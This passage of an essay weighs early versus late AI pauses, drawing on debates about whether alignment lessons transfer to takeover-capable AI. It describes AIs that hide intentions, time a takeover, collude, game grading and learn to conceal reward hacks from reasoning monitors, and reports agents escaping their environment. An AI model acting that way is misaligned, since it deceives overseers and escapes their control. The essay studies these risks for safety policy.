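Barak is still not confident that things will go well. He thinks people may see many failures, explain them away and still end in catastrophe, and he says current alignment methods will not be enough. He expects humanity to have many shots at getting AI safety right, and thinks it is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots". But if there will be many shots, he does not think the near-total ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want is the right policy.

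Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, had drawn a similar distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He disagreed that they can't learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand, and thought Yudkowsky often slid from the first claim to the second. He argued that researchers can build small-scale versions of alignment failures and find out what fixes them, as in other fields. The difference is that a company can build a powerful AI without having solved the problem, and it may be unclear which small-scale failures resemble the real one. Christiano thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

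The essay *Continuity Assumptions* lists some of the in-between systems that researchers could study if progress is smooth. Some AIs might be slightly better than humans in an important field but still bad at planning to kill everyone. Others might try to deceive people but do it badly. These would be especially useful, because researchers could catch them and find out how the deception arose.

MIRI also expects that the first AIs to notice they are in training and plot to deceive their evaluators will be relatively bad at it. It worries that observers will see them fail and decide that this kind of behaviour is no threat. So both sides expect some of the same warning signs, but they disagree about how much people will learn from them.

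### What smooth progress leaves unsolved

Yudkowsky replied to Barak in the discussion that continuous motion from Before to After "does not change the need to generalize across them". Another commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the two periods differ, but thought they might still be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. An argument as abstract as Yudkowsky's does not show why AI should be any different. Someone else replied that an AI able to take over with confidence has a reason to defect that weaker AIs mostly lack, but admitted having little to add beyond intuition. That reason to defect makes the difference more worrying than a change of continent, but it doesn't show how likely a given alignment method is to fail.

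A further objection is that the failures people learn from differ from the one that would kill them. Developers may get better at making models hard to trick into breaking their rules, or at stopping models from resisting changes to their goals. One commenter pressed Barak to explain why methods that solve these problems should also work on a model that can take over and might try to, and compared the change to a football team going from training to match day.

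Barak replied that there is no single decisive test. He said models are already in use, and developers only have to get from one problem to the next, slightly harder one. The commenter had also asked whether AIs will ever be able to take over. Barak agreed that once AI is deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure, AIs that all turned malicious at once could cause damage up to human extinction. He hopes that people will have strong ways to measure and control the risk by then. This is close to accepting that there is an After, when AIs could take over, and hoping that a long enough Before will have prepared people for it.

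Smooth progress can also produce sudden changes in behaviour. One commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try only when the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days it behaves well, and the researchers get reassuring results. On day 23 it commits fully to a takeover, although its abilities have changed no more that day than on any other.

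A very cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five percentage points. The AI would then make its attempt on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. The company would probably stop it and learn something important, but it would have taken an 18% risk of losing control to get one observation. Barak objected that this example assumes a single AI that cares only about escaping and taking over. With many copies, he thinks, some would give themselves away.

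Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Barak that people will probably be able to study AIs that hide their intentions, but he describes how this could go badly. Suppose AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide what they want, and AIs at a much higher level, Y, can take over together. If the AIs above X are patient and on the same side, researchers can study only those below X but need methods that work all the way up to Y.

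The AIs below X may also be a poor guide to those above it, because they are the ones that can't hide. Those just below X are hard to catch, so if researchers catch fewer of them after using a new training method, the method may have made the AIs honest, or it may have made them slightly better at hiding. Barak agreed that hidden intentions and cooperation between AIs are among the most difficult things to study, but he thought researchers could still get useful results from current models, even if the result was that the problem is getting worse and nobody has a good solution.

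In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a more general account of hidden failures. People are good at fixing problems they can see, so he expects the fatal problems to be mostly ones they can't. He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. The enemy runs water through a heap of dung and later mixes the result with coal and sulphur. The process looks strange to the lord, but no more dangerous than a religious ceremony, until the mixture explodes. Watching every step would not have helped the lord, because he didn't know what to look for.

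Wentworth thinks that training AI on human ratings makes this worse. Raters give low scores to the problems they notice, so training removes those problems and leaves the ones they miss. After enough rounds, the raters see no problems, which is what they would see whether the AI was safe or still had problems they couldn't detect. This can happen even if the AI isn't planning to deceive anyone.

One of Barak's own co-authors on a study of scheming similarly predicted that as AI companies' models become more aware of their situation and receive more safety training, the observed rate of misbehaviour will by default fall to zero, and this will look like progress. Another commenter thought that companies were already in a loop where they see a failure, spend too little on understanding it, and find a patch that makes it less common once it starts to get in the way of the product. They then build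 a stronger model, whose remaining misalignment is harder to detect.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expects progress to be continuous but too fast for Barak's plan. He does not expect an AI to take over its company's data centre, cause further trouble, and then be caught and shut down before some other AI succeeds for good. If he expected several such failures, he would agree that people would have several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful. He also doubts that each model will be better aligned than the last. Companies' tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so the kinds they miss could be getting worse while the test results improve.

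### Ten steps, with and without repair

An invented example shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose there are ten steps from today's models to the first one capable of takeover, and an alignment method has a 95% chance of carrying over at each step. If nobody repairs the method when it fails, the chance that it still works after all ten steps is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. So even if progress is smooth and each step looks fairly safe, the whole sequence can be very dangerous.

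But people do repair failures. Suppose that at each of the first nine steps, researchers notice and fix nine out of ten failures. Each of those steps then goes wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the chance of getting through all ten rises from 60% to 91%. Fixing every failure at the first nine steps would raise it to at most 95%, because a failure at the tenth leaves nobody able to make repairs.

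Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that the last step is like the others. The table shows the result if the method has only a 50% chance of still working at that step.

| Failures that researchers fix at the first nine steps | Chance of success if the last step is 95% reliable | Chance of success if the last step is 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 32% |
| Half | 76% | 40% |
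| Nine in ten | 91% | 48% |
| All | 95% | 50% |

The argument therefore doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. It requires either that the last step be unusually likely to make alignment methods fail, or that many of the earlier failures stay hidden. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly defend the first claim, while Wentworth and Greenblatt give reasons to believe the second. Barak denies both. He expects the last step to be much like the one before it, and researchers to find most failures.

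The example treats the steps as independent, and dropping that assumption could help either side. A method that has kept working through nine changes of model may work for some solid reason, which would make it more likely to work after the tenth. But if every test has the same blind spot, the problems that remain by the tenth step will be the ones that researchers don't know how to detect.

Fixing a model may also get harder the more often developers do it. A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog defends trial and error, but concedes that reusing the same set of tests many times undermines them. If developers keep changing a model until it passes, they may end up with one that is good at passing the tests without being safe. The post proposes using about six different safeguards, on the expectation that no model of the relevant ability could defeat all of them at once. It calls this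 the best available option if progress stays fast, but admits that the approach largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety.

There may also be more than one step at which failure is final. Another commenter on Barak's post pointed out that people who align one superintelligence will have to align a stronger one the next year, and that they could not recover from a single failure. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at five in a row would be 77%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since an aligned superintelligence could help align its successor.

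### What happened in 2026

The best evidence on how smoothly abilities are rising comes from METR, which measures an AI's "time horizon". A time horizon of one hour means the AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers can be checked, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

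This steady growth supports Barak's view that abilities rise continuously. But in 2025 he assumed that time horizons were growing about fourfold a year, at which rate a tenfold rise would take about 20 months. It now takes 12 months. To fix a failure, researchers have to notice it, trace its cause, change the training and check the result. If this takes six months, the time horizon will have more than tripled before they finish. Kokotajlo's picture of continuous but fast progress therefore fits the new figures better than the long road Barak described.

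A time horizon does not measure alignment or the ability to take over, and a smooth average over many tasks could hide a sudden change in one important skill. Models did much worse when METR tried some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

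Barak can cite these results as an example of different skills improving at different times. They also fit Byrnes's view that AI struggles most when it has no reliable external way to tell good ideas from bad ones. But they don't show what will happen when AI's judgement improves. If poor judgement is the main thing preventing AIs from doing research by themselves, a modest improvement in it could greatly expand what they can do.

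Newsroom America also mentions an earlier, heavily redacted METR study, which claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That is far from a model training its successor with no human help, which Barak thought was the only process that could produce a real break. But AI companies have moved closer to it since he wrote.

The clearest evidence about hidden failures comes from an accident at Google. Many AIs write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble such as "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its most capable models, reports the results of a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released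 Google model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the course of training, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. Anyone reading only the reasoning might have thought the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the scoring procedure did not have access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less in the first run.

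This is the pattern Wentworth described, and it happened without any sign of a model plotting against its developers. MIRI had also warned in 2025 that if developers reject AIs for having dangerous thoughts, they may drive those thoughts "underground". The result is evidence against any plan that treats a fall in visible misbehaviour as proof of better alignment.

The case also supports Barak, because Google's researchers found the problem in a small model, where it did little harm, and compared two runs to work out the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In the ten-step example, this would be an early failure that researchers noticed and fixed.

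The researchers could notice the hack because it left traces in the solution, which they could check without trusting the reasoning. An AI waiting for a chance to take over might leave no traces, since it would do its work well until then. Google's result shows that researchers can find a hidden failure when they have a second way to check for it, but not whether they would have one in the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

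Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The lack of sabotage is good news about the model's behavior in such tests, which are a version of Bob's year in the town. The results are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested, and OpenAI has found that one of its newer models showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

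One of OpenAI's internal models reached the internet, and what followed was closer to what Barak predicted. People saw the failure, it fell far short of a catastrophe, and the company changed its plans in response. A few more failures like this, each followed by a repair that still worked on the next model, would make Barak's sequence of lessons more believable. But they would not reveal how many AIs were hiding well enough to escape notice, which is why Greenblatt's example is harder to answer than the claim that no warnings will come.

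## If little carries over, why stop now and not later?

Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares are right that even a long series of failures and repairs would teach developers little about an AI that could take over. That weakens the usual case for delaying a halt, but it does not by itself mean development should stop this year. There are other reasons to delay, and their strength depends on how dangerous delay is.

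### What do stronger models offer?

Alignment research went badly when researchers had no capable models to study. According to the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, they had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to work with before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. They spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and occasional toy experiments, and MIRI has since admitted that its efforts failed.

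In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says that practical progress on alignment has mostly come with progress in AI generally. For example, nobody could monitor written reasoning until models reasoned in writing.

Supporters of an early halt can accept all of this, because they question how long such lessons last. Pachocki gives them some support by reporting that OpenAI can rely less and less on its models' written reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it and at solving problems without it. He hopes to fix this, but the decline has begun while the models are still weak AI.

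Stronger models could also do alignment research themselves. Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, write in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they will need AIs working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment. Even if nothing learned from studying a weak AI transferred, that AI might help somebody find a theory that did. Poor transfer alone therefore doesn't make stronger models useless for alignment, so MIRI also needs its separate claim that relying on unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence is unsound. But researchers would still have every existing model during a halt, so people who want to halt later have to argue that the next models would add a lot.

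Even if more years of weak AI taught us nothing about controlling stronger AI, many people would still want them for other reasons. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If everyone knew that takeover-capable AI was exactly 20 years away, they could accept that no lesson would transfer and still enjoy 19 years of new medicines before stopping. Anyone who argues for an early halt because lessons transfer poorly must therefore also believe that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous.

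### Where does the danger begin?

Anyone who plans to stop just short of takeover-capable AI has to recognise the last safe model before building the next one. A commenter on Katja Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible doubts anyone could do this. Developers would have to understand one model well enough to predict that its successor would be catastrophic, and have a reliable way to tell safe models from dangerous ones. If they built a dangerous model, they would also have to contain it.

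Pachocki's account of his own work supports these doubts. He calls large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how its models will behave in new situations. As AIs overtake people in more areas, he also finds it harder to tell exactly how capable they are.

Developers may even misjudge a model they have already tested. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) worried about "post-training enhancements", techniques and tools that make an existing model more capable without another expensive training run. If thieves stole a model and copies spread, someone might find a way to make it dangerous when its developers could no longer recall it. Holden Karnofsky then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

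Rapid progress makes it more serious to misjudge how capable AI must be before it is dangerous. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If someone overestimated the time horizon at which takeover becomes possible by a factor of ten, AI would reach it about a year before they expected. This is only an illustration, but it also shows that caution may require fairly little sacrifice, since a tenfold safety margin would mean stopping only about a year sooner.

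So far, companies have tended to discover dangers after something has gone wrong. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in August and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. The agents did little damage, so OpenAI could respond afterwards. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. That would still be far from taking control of humanity, but much closer to it than anything a chatbot could do in 2023.

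People can be unsure which model will be the last safe one and still be confident that a particular model is safe. The commenter who doubted that anyone could recognise the last safe model was also 99% confident that the models the US government was then blocking could not end civilisation. Even when developers are nearly sure that the next model is safe, whether they should build it depends on what they gain by it. A small risk may be worth taking if each new model teaches them a lot about aligning a superintelligence, but if it teaches them almost nothing, they need some other benefit to justify the same risk.

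Karnofsky worried about the danger line but did not believe that lessons from weak models transfer poorly. In 2023, when Amodei thought researchers could learn too little from existing models, Karnofsky thought they could already learn "a huge amount" by studying them. Yet if everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate worldwide pause, because he could not rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous model. His position suggests a different answer to Amodei's gold mine argument. If researchers have barely begun to learn from the models they have, they may not need stronger ones yet.

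### Could stopping get harder?

Grace and the writer Michael Dickens give reasons for stopping early that would hold even if every alignment lesson transferred well. Grace argues that one pause makes the next easier, and that nobody should want to try pausing for the first time when everything depends on it. She thinks many people dislike AI but feel powerless to change its course, and that seeing institutions restrain it would encourage them to ask for more.

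Dickens thinks pausing when AI reaches human level would be harder than pausing as soon as possible. Human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby hard to keep building it. AI good enough to speed up safety research would also speed up research into more capable AI, probably by more, because capabilities are easier to measure. One person in a garage with a good model might then be able to do work that used to require a team of experts, and inspectors would struggle to find secret projects.

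He also doubts that a company could choose the right moment to give up its lead. It would be weighing a certain loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe, and could tell itself that a rival might cause the catastrophe anyway.

People already dislike AI, and Dickens admits that if it starts taking their jobs, they may demand a pause strongly enough to outweigh the money. He hopes they will, but doesn't think this is a reason to put off trying. His point about secret research is harder to answer, because even very strong public support for a pause would not make a small project easier to find.

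### Can governments stop AI quickly?

Commenters argued over Grace's claim that stopping takes time, because the US government had just acted quickly. Vonk (2026) recalls in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the government pulled Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, around June 2026. Commenters also mentioned a government request to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

One commenter took this as evidence that the government could stop development quickly if frightened enough. It could tell the big American companies to stop, get perhaps 80% of the way to a proper pause, and work out the details later. The commenter thought an agreement with China would take longer, but probably not so long that Chinese companies would catch up. The commenter still agreed with Grace that people should work for a pause now, because building political will takes time.

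Others replied that the government had restricted the release of models, not their development. One called this kind of pause "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought it roughly neutral for safety, because it slightly reduces the incentive to build stronger models but makes it much harder for outsiders to examine the models companies have.

A third commenter expected a much slower process. Supporters would first have to persuade the public and policymakers, then work out how to keep track of the chips. Governments would negotiate, fail, and negotiate again before agreeing to a pause starting two years later. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, AI time horizons would double almost seven times in those two years, making them about 100 times as long.

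By September, Vonk was writing his article with Fable 5.1, which supports the view that these restrictions were not much like a halt. The government had shown that it could quickly take a model away from customers, who would notice if it came back. But nobody has yet shown that a government can quickly make sure a company is not training the next model in its own data centres. A fast emergency response would also help only if the emergency was obvious and people survived it.

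### Could a pause come too early?

Although Karnofsky wanted a global pause in principle, he worried that campaigning for one would lead to a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress after the ban would be faster than if there had been no ban. If the rules depended on trust, the people most worried about AI might leave its development to those who worried least.

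His view of a pause depended heavily on the details. He thought a US ban on training runs larger than the biggest so far would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly limit the risks. This held even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not yet joined. But he would have opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably reverse. His worries are therefore a better argument against a pause that is unlikely to last than against an early one.

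A premature pause might also use up political will. Karnofsky warned that if nothing terrible happened, the public might decide that the pause's supporters had "cried wolf". One of Grace's commenters thought an early pause was about as likely to raise the chance of a later one as to lower it.

Several others argued about what Covid showed. One thought lockdowns had left people less willing to accept such measures again, even though scientists had learned a lot. Another replied that a pause in AI research would barely affect most people's daily lives. The comparison suggests that practice makes the next attempt easier mainly when people think the first was worthwhile. That could be a problem for an early halt, because if it works, there will be no disaster to point to and the halt may look unnecessary.

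The idea that the world can pause for only a few months is less convincing. Another commenter pointed out that this limit usually applies to a company or country pausing alone with a few months' lead over its rivals. If everyone stopped, nobody would be using up a lead. But if the world could manage only a short pause, the poor transfer of lessons from weak models might be a reason to save it until models are closer to being dangerous.

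In the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant proposed a conditional pause as an alternative. Developers would keep going until a model reached a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and operating on its own. They could then continue only after showing that the danger would not arise.

The participant thought many more people would support a pause triggered by tests than an immediate one, since most can agree not to build a very dangerous AI, and nobody would have to stop anything they were already doing. Researchers could also work with stronger models before the pause began. Growing evidence of danger would strengthen the will to pause, which might make the pause last longer. The participant accepted that the tests might trigger a pause too late, but thought a low enough threshold would make this very unlikely.

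If alignment lessons transfer poorly, access to stronger models is less useful, but a conditional pause would still attract wider support. Its main weakness is the test that triggers it. A low threshold helps if people are unsure how much of an ability is dangerous, but not if they are testing the wrong ability or if the model can hide what it can do. The lower the threshold, the more a conditional pause resembles an early halt. If today's models are already above it, both policies would mean halting now.

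### What have the companies promised?

The leading companies have moved towards conditional slowdowns. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Developers don't yet have a way to check on one another, and Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

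Anthropic says any one company could pause immediately, but thinks this would mainly change which company was ahead. Some critics doubt its sincerity. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks the company wants people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take".

OpenAI's statements tie slowing down more to danger than to what rivals do. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Pachocki later wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard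 if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supports an early halt. Altman has written that pacing is not stopping (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

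The difference between a conditional promise and an early halt matters most when nobody can tell how dangerous the next model will be. Companies that have made only a conditional promise will probably build it, because they keep building until they find an unacceptable danger or can verify that their rivals have stopped. Companies under a halt won't build it until somebody has shown that doing so is safe. A very strict safety test could remove much of this difference by making developers prove that each model is safe before they train it.

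Conditional promises could still make a halt easier to arrange. If the main companies mean what they say, a government would not have to persuade any of them to accept a loss that its rivals avoided. It would have to provide the checks and perhaps legal permission, since competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver to allow this, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

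## How much transfer would change the conclusion?

Companies that promise to slow down once their models look dangerous are planning to stop late. Supporters of an early halt object that more years with weak AI would teach developers little about AI that could take over. But poor transfer can also be a reason to stop late. If what researchers learn from one model soon goes out of date, they might do better to save their time for models that are nearly dangerous. So the case for an early halt also depends on where transfer fails.

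### A cliff or a slope

Transfer might fail all at once, at the point where AI becomes able to take over. Lessons would carry over well from one safe model to the next, but not to models beyond that point. Developers would then learn hardly more about models that could take over by studying one just short of that point than by studying a much weaker one. Since building the stronger model would also be more dangerous, this favours stopping early.

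Transfer might also fade gradually, with each increase in ability making older lessons a little less reliable. Models just below the danger threshold would then be the best guide to those just above it. This favours stopping later, because researchers who stopped early would spend the pause studying systems that had much less in common with the dangerous ones.

In the example of Bob, the co-worker who might become dictator, lessons from his past behavior stop carrying over abruptly, at the point where nobody can stop him. If Bob behaves well only because somebody still could, he will behave well as mayor of a town and as governor of a province. People who watch him run the province will learn no more about his plans for the country than they learned in the town.

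In the story of the delivery at near light speed, which people tell in support of an early halt, Newton's laws become less accurate gradually as speed increases. As measured from Earth, a clock on a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light runs about 0.5% slow, and at half the speed of light it runs about 13% slow. Scientists who could send out faster and faster test ships would have seen the error growing long before the real delivery. If AI is like this, the story is an argument for testing closer to the dangerous conditions, provided that the tests are safe.

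Yudkowsky and Soares think no weak AI has a real chance to take over. That is equally true of every model below the line, which suggests a cliff. But they also think an AI's mind may change a great deal as it becomes a superintelligence. That suggests a slope, since a model just below the line should have less left to change.

Stronger models could even be less informative than weaker ones. If Greenblatt is right that AIs above a certain level of ability may be able to hide what they want, studying AIs above that level would be more dangerous and produce worse evidence.

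Good transfer alone does not justify delaying a halt. Stronger models would also have to be much more informative than existing ones. If researchers could learn a great deal from any model, they could learn it from the ones they already have, which was roughly Karnofsky's view in 2023.

### The argument for saving the time

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors, who include Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, expect stronger models to be much more informative than weaker ones.

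One of the scenario's authors argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of how much good it does, partly because lessons from one phase of AI may transfer badly to another. The author's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. If the world had held a long slowdown before then to study safety, researchers would have worked on other kinds of AI and would have had to discard most of their findings once transformers arrived.

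On this view, a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the risk of takeover much more than a ten-year pause while AI is still weak. The same author thinks solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, and that capable AIs could do much of that work quickly. The author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with ten years of Plan A done well, 50% with ten years of crude limits on computing power that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown.

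These are one person's rough guesses. The crude slowdown also lacks Plan A's AI helpers and careful regulation, so we can't tell how much of the 45-point gap comes from studying the wrong models. The author thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than nothing, though it could backfire.

In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a team member says the plan relies on a very long period when AIs are at about human level and many people have access to them. The team hopes these people would make progress on problems it has not solved, such as how to make AIs good at philosophy.

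*Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* makes a similar argument. Ten years before language models became dominant in the field, nobody was preparing for them, which casts doubt on the value of the alignment work people did then. Most of the good work should therefore come in the last few years before human-level AI, when researchers can see what kind of system they have. It would make little difference whether those years came soon, with language models, or a decade later, with something nobody has thought of yet.

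However, the transformer example supports a late pause only if the last big design change comes before the pause. Developers who stop just short of dangerous AI can't know whether someone will later invent a design that changes AI as much as the transformer did. If someone does, the findings from the late pause will no longer apply, just as those from an early pause would not. The more often AI changes in ways that make old research useless, the harder it is to find a safe level of AI close enough to the dangerous level for research to carry over.

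The example is also about research on particular systems. Theory-first research looks for facts about minds and goals that hold for any design, so those facts would still apply to a new one. They help the case for an early halt only if researchers can find them without seeing the new design, and the theorists who worked before GPT-3 made little progress.

### Could a pause come before the useful period?

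*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a more general argument for stopping later. It describes a "critical window", the range of AI abilities shortly before serious danger in which preparation does the most good. In that window, researchers can experiment on something close to the ability that worries them, including by deliberately building a model with the flaw they want to understand. Their AI assistants are also most useful then. People who pause before the window use their time on less valuable work and don't find out where the window begins.

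Researchers may even end up with less time inside the window than if nobody had paused. This would happen if progress sped up after the pause, as Karnofsky feared, and the fast stretch fell inside the window.

This is a good objection to a six-month pause. It is weaker against an open-ended halt, because MIRI does not want anyone to race through the window afterwards just because they have waited. The essay's other point, that researchers who stay at one level of ability will eventually run out of useful things to do, applies to both. The essay proposes letting abilities rise slowly and adjusting the speed as evidence comes in.

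*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* also proposes a slow climb, in which the progress AI made in 2025 would take five to ten years, partly because alignment research may be unable to advance without stronger models. A commenter replies that it may be able to advance without them, since hardly anyone has worked on the theory. If a pause shows that researchers do need stronger models, governments can lift it and let developers continue slowly. Pausing early by mistake would delay AI by some years, but a mistaken climb might be impossible to undo.

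Another commenter responds to people who compare aligning future AI today to making jetliners safe in the age of propeller planes, pointing out that nobody has made the propeller planes safe yet. Developers have tricks that keep their models working most of the time, and when one fails, they often can't fully explain why. The commenter would have everyone stop after each advance, and build a stronger AI only once there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing one.

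Increasing AI capability in steps makes the most sense if transfer fades gradually, because the lessons from each step then only have to hold until the next one. It also fits the argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at every stage to make sure the next stage's AIs won't destroy humanity. They need that time even if AIs do most of the alignment research. But if transfer drops off suddenly, the last step is as dangerous as it would have been without the earlier ones.

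### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how much the conclusion depends on the shape of transfer. It assumes that the world will pause AI development once, for Y years, either now or when AI is more capable. The world succeeds if someone discovers how to build superintelligence safely before the pause ends.

Chance of success = (1 − h)(1 − e^(−(θ + a)Y))

Here h is the risk that the climb to the pause level ends in catastrophe. The yearly rate of theoretical progress is θ, which is the same at any level. The yearly rate of progress from studying models at the pause level is a, which counts only lessons that would still hold for takeover-capable AI. One can think of θ + a as the yearly rate of making the crucial discovery, so a rate of 0.05 means about a 5% chance in any given year. The first bracket is the chance of surviving the climb, and the second is the chance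 of making the discovery during the pause.

All the inputs below are invented. Theory advances at 0.05 a year, and the climbing risk is zero for an early pause and 20% for a late one. With a cliff, *a* is zero for both pauses. With a slope, *a* is 0.01 for the early pause and 0.15 for the late one, so the stronger models are 15 times as informative.

| Length of pause | Shape of transfer | Success with an early pause | Success with a late pause |
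|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Cliff | 63% | 51% |
| 20 years | Slope | 70% | 79% |
| 3 years | Cliff | 14% | 11% |
| 3 years | Slope | 16% | 36% |

With a cliff, researchers have to rely on theory whether they pause early or late, and over 20 years they have a 63% chance of finding the answer. Pausing late doesn't improve that chance, and the world must first survive the climb, so the overall chance falls to 51%.

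With a slope, a late pause of 20 years is almost certain to produce the answer if the world gets that far, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from the climb to stronger models. The late pause is better until the risk of disaster during the climb passes about 29%. Someone could therefore agree that stronger models are 15 times as informative and still want to stop now, if they thought that risk was one in three. If the risk is 20%, stronger models need to be a little over five times as informative for the late pause to be better.

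In a three-year pause, theory has little time to progress, and both plans do badly if there is a cliff. If there is a slope, the late pause is more than twice as likely to succeed as the early one, and it remains the better choice until the climbing risk passes about 63%. Anyone who expects the world to manage only a short pause, and who thinks transfer fades gradually, therefore has a strong reason to save the pause for later.

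Even with the slope, an early pause does better than a late one if both last about 27 years or more. At 50 years, the early pause has a 95% chance of success and the late one 80%. Researchers who learn slowly eventually catch up, but extra years do not reduce the risk already taken during the climb. MIRI's two demands therefore fit together better than they might seem to. If the halt can last as long as necessary, researchers have time to learn slowly from weak models, so the case for stopping early no longer requires that nothing transfers. But if agreements tend to collapse after a few years, the case depends much more on the cliff.

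The model can also be used to test the reply that governments could pause now and lift the pause later. With the slope, pausing for ten years early, then climbing to the higher level and pausing for ten more, gives an 83% chance of success. This is slightly better than pausing for all 20 years at the higher level, because the early decade has a 45% chance of producing the answer and so avoiding the 20% risk of the climb. With only three years of pause in total, one early year and two late ones give a 31% chance, which is worse than pausing for all three at the higher level.

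Stopping early isn't necessarily best, even if nothing learned by studying weaker AIs carries over to stronger ones. If stronger AIs could double the speed of theoretical research, a late 20-year pause would have a 69% chance of success, compared with 63% for an early one. MIRI would reject this assumption, because it doesn't trust unaligned AIs to help solve alignment.

The model treats success as one discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, but researchers may run out of things to learn from a given AI system. It also assumes that people will recognise the right answer, whereas MIRI fears that those in charge would accept a wrong one. It leaves out the benefits of having stronger AI sooner. Its most serious omission may be uncertainty about h. Nobody knows its value, and people who misjudge the danger line could take a much larger risk than they intended.

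*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains a more detailed model, in which a developer can pause for 12 months during a rapid rise in AI abilities. The calculations vary how much safety knowledge survives to the end of that rise and how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. If all the knowledge survives, pausing immediately is best, even when safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Presumably this is because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger at every later stage.

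If only half the knowledge survives and safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start is 9.2 months in. So in this model, forgetting does make it better to wait, but only slightly. The best-timed pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. If safety research doesn't become more productive, the best start is after 2.1 months and the benefit is the same to within a tenth of a point. In these cases, whether the developer pauses matters far more than exactly when.

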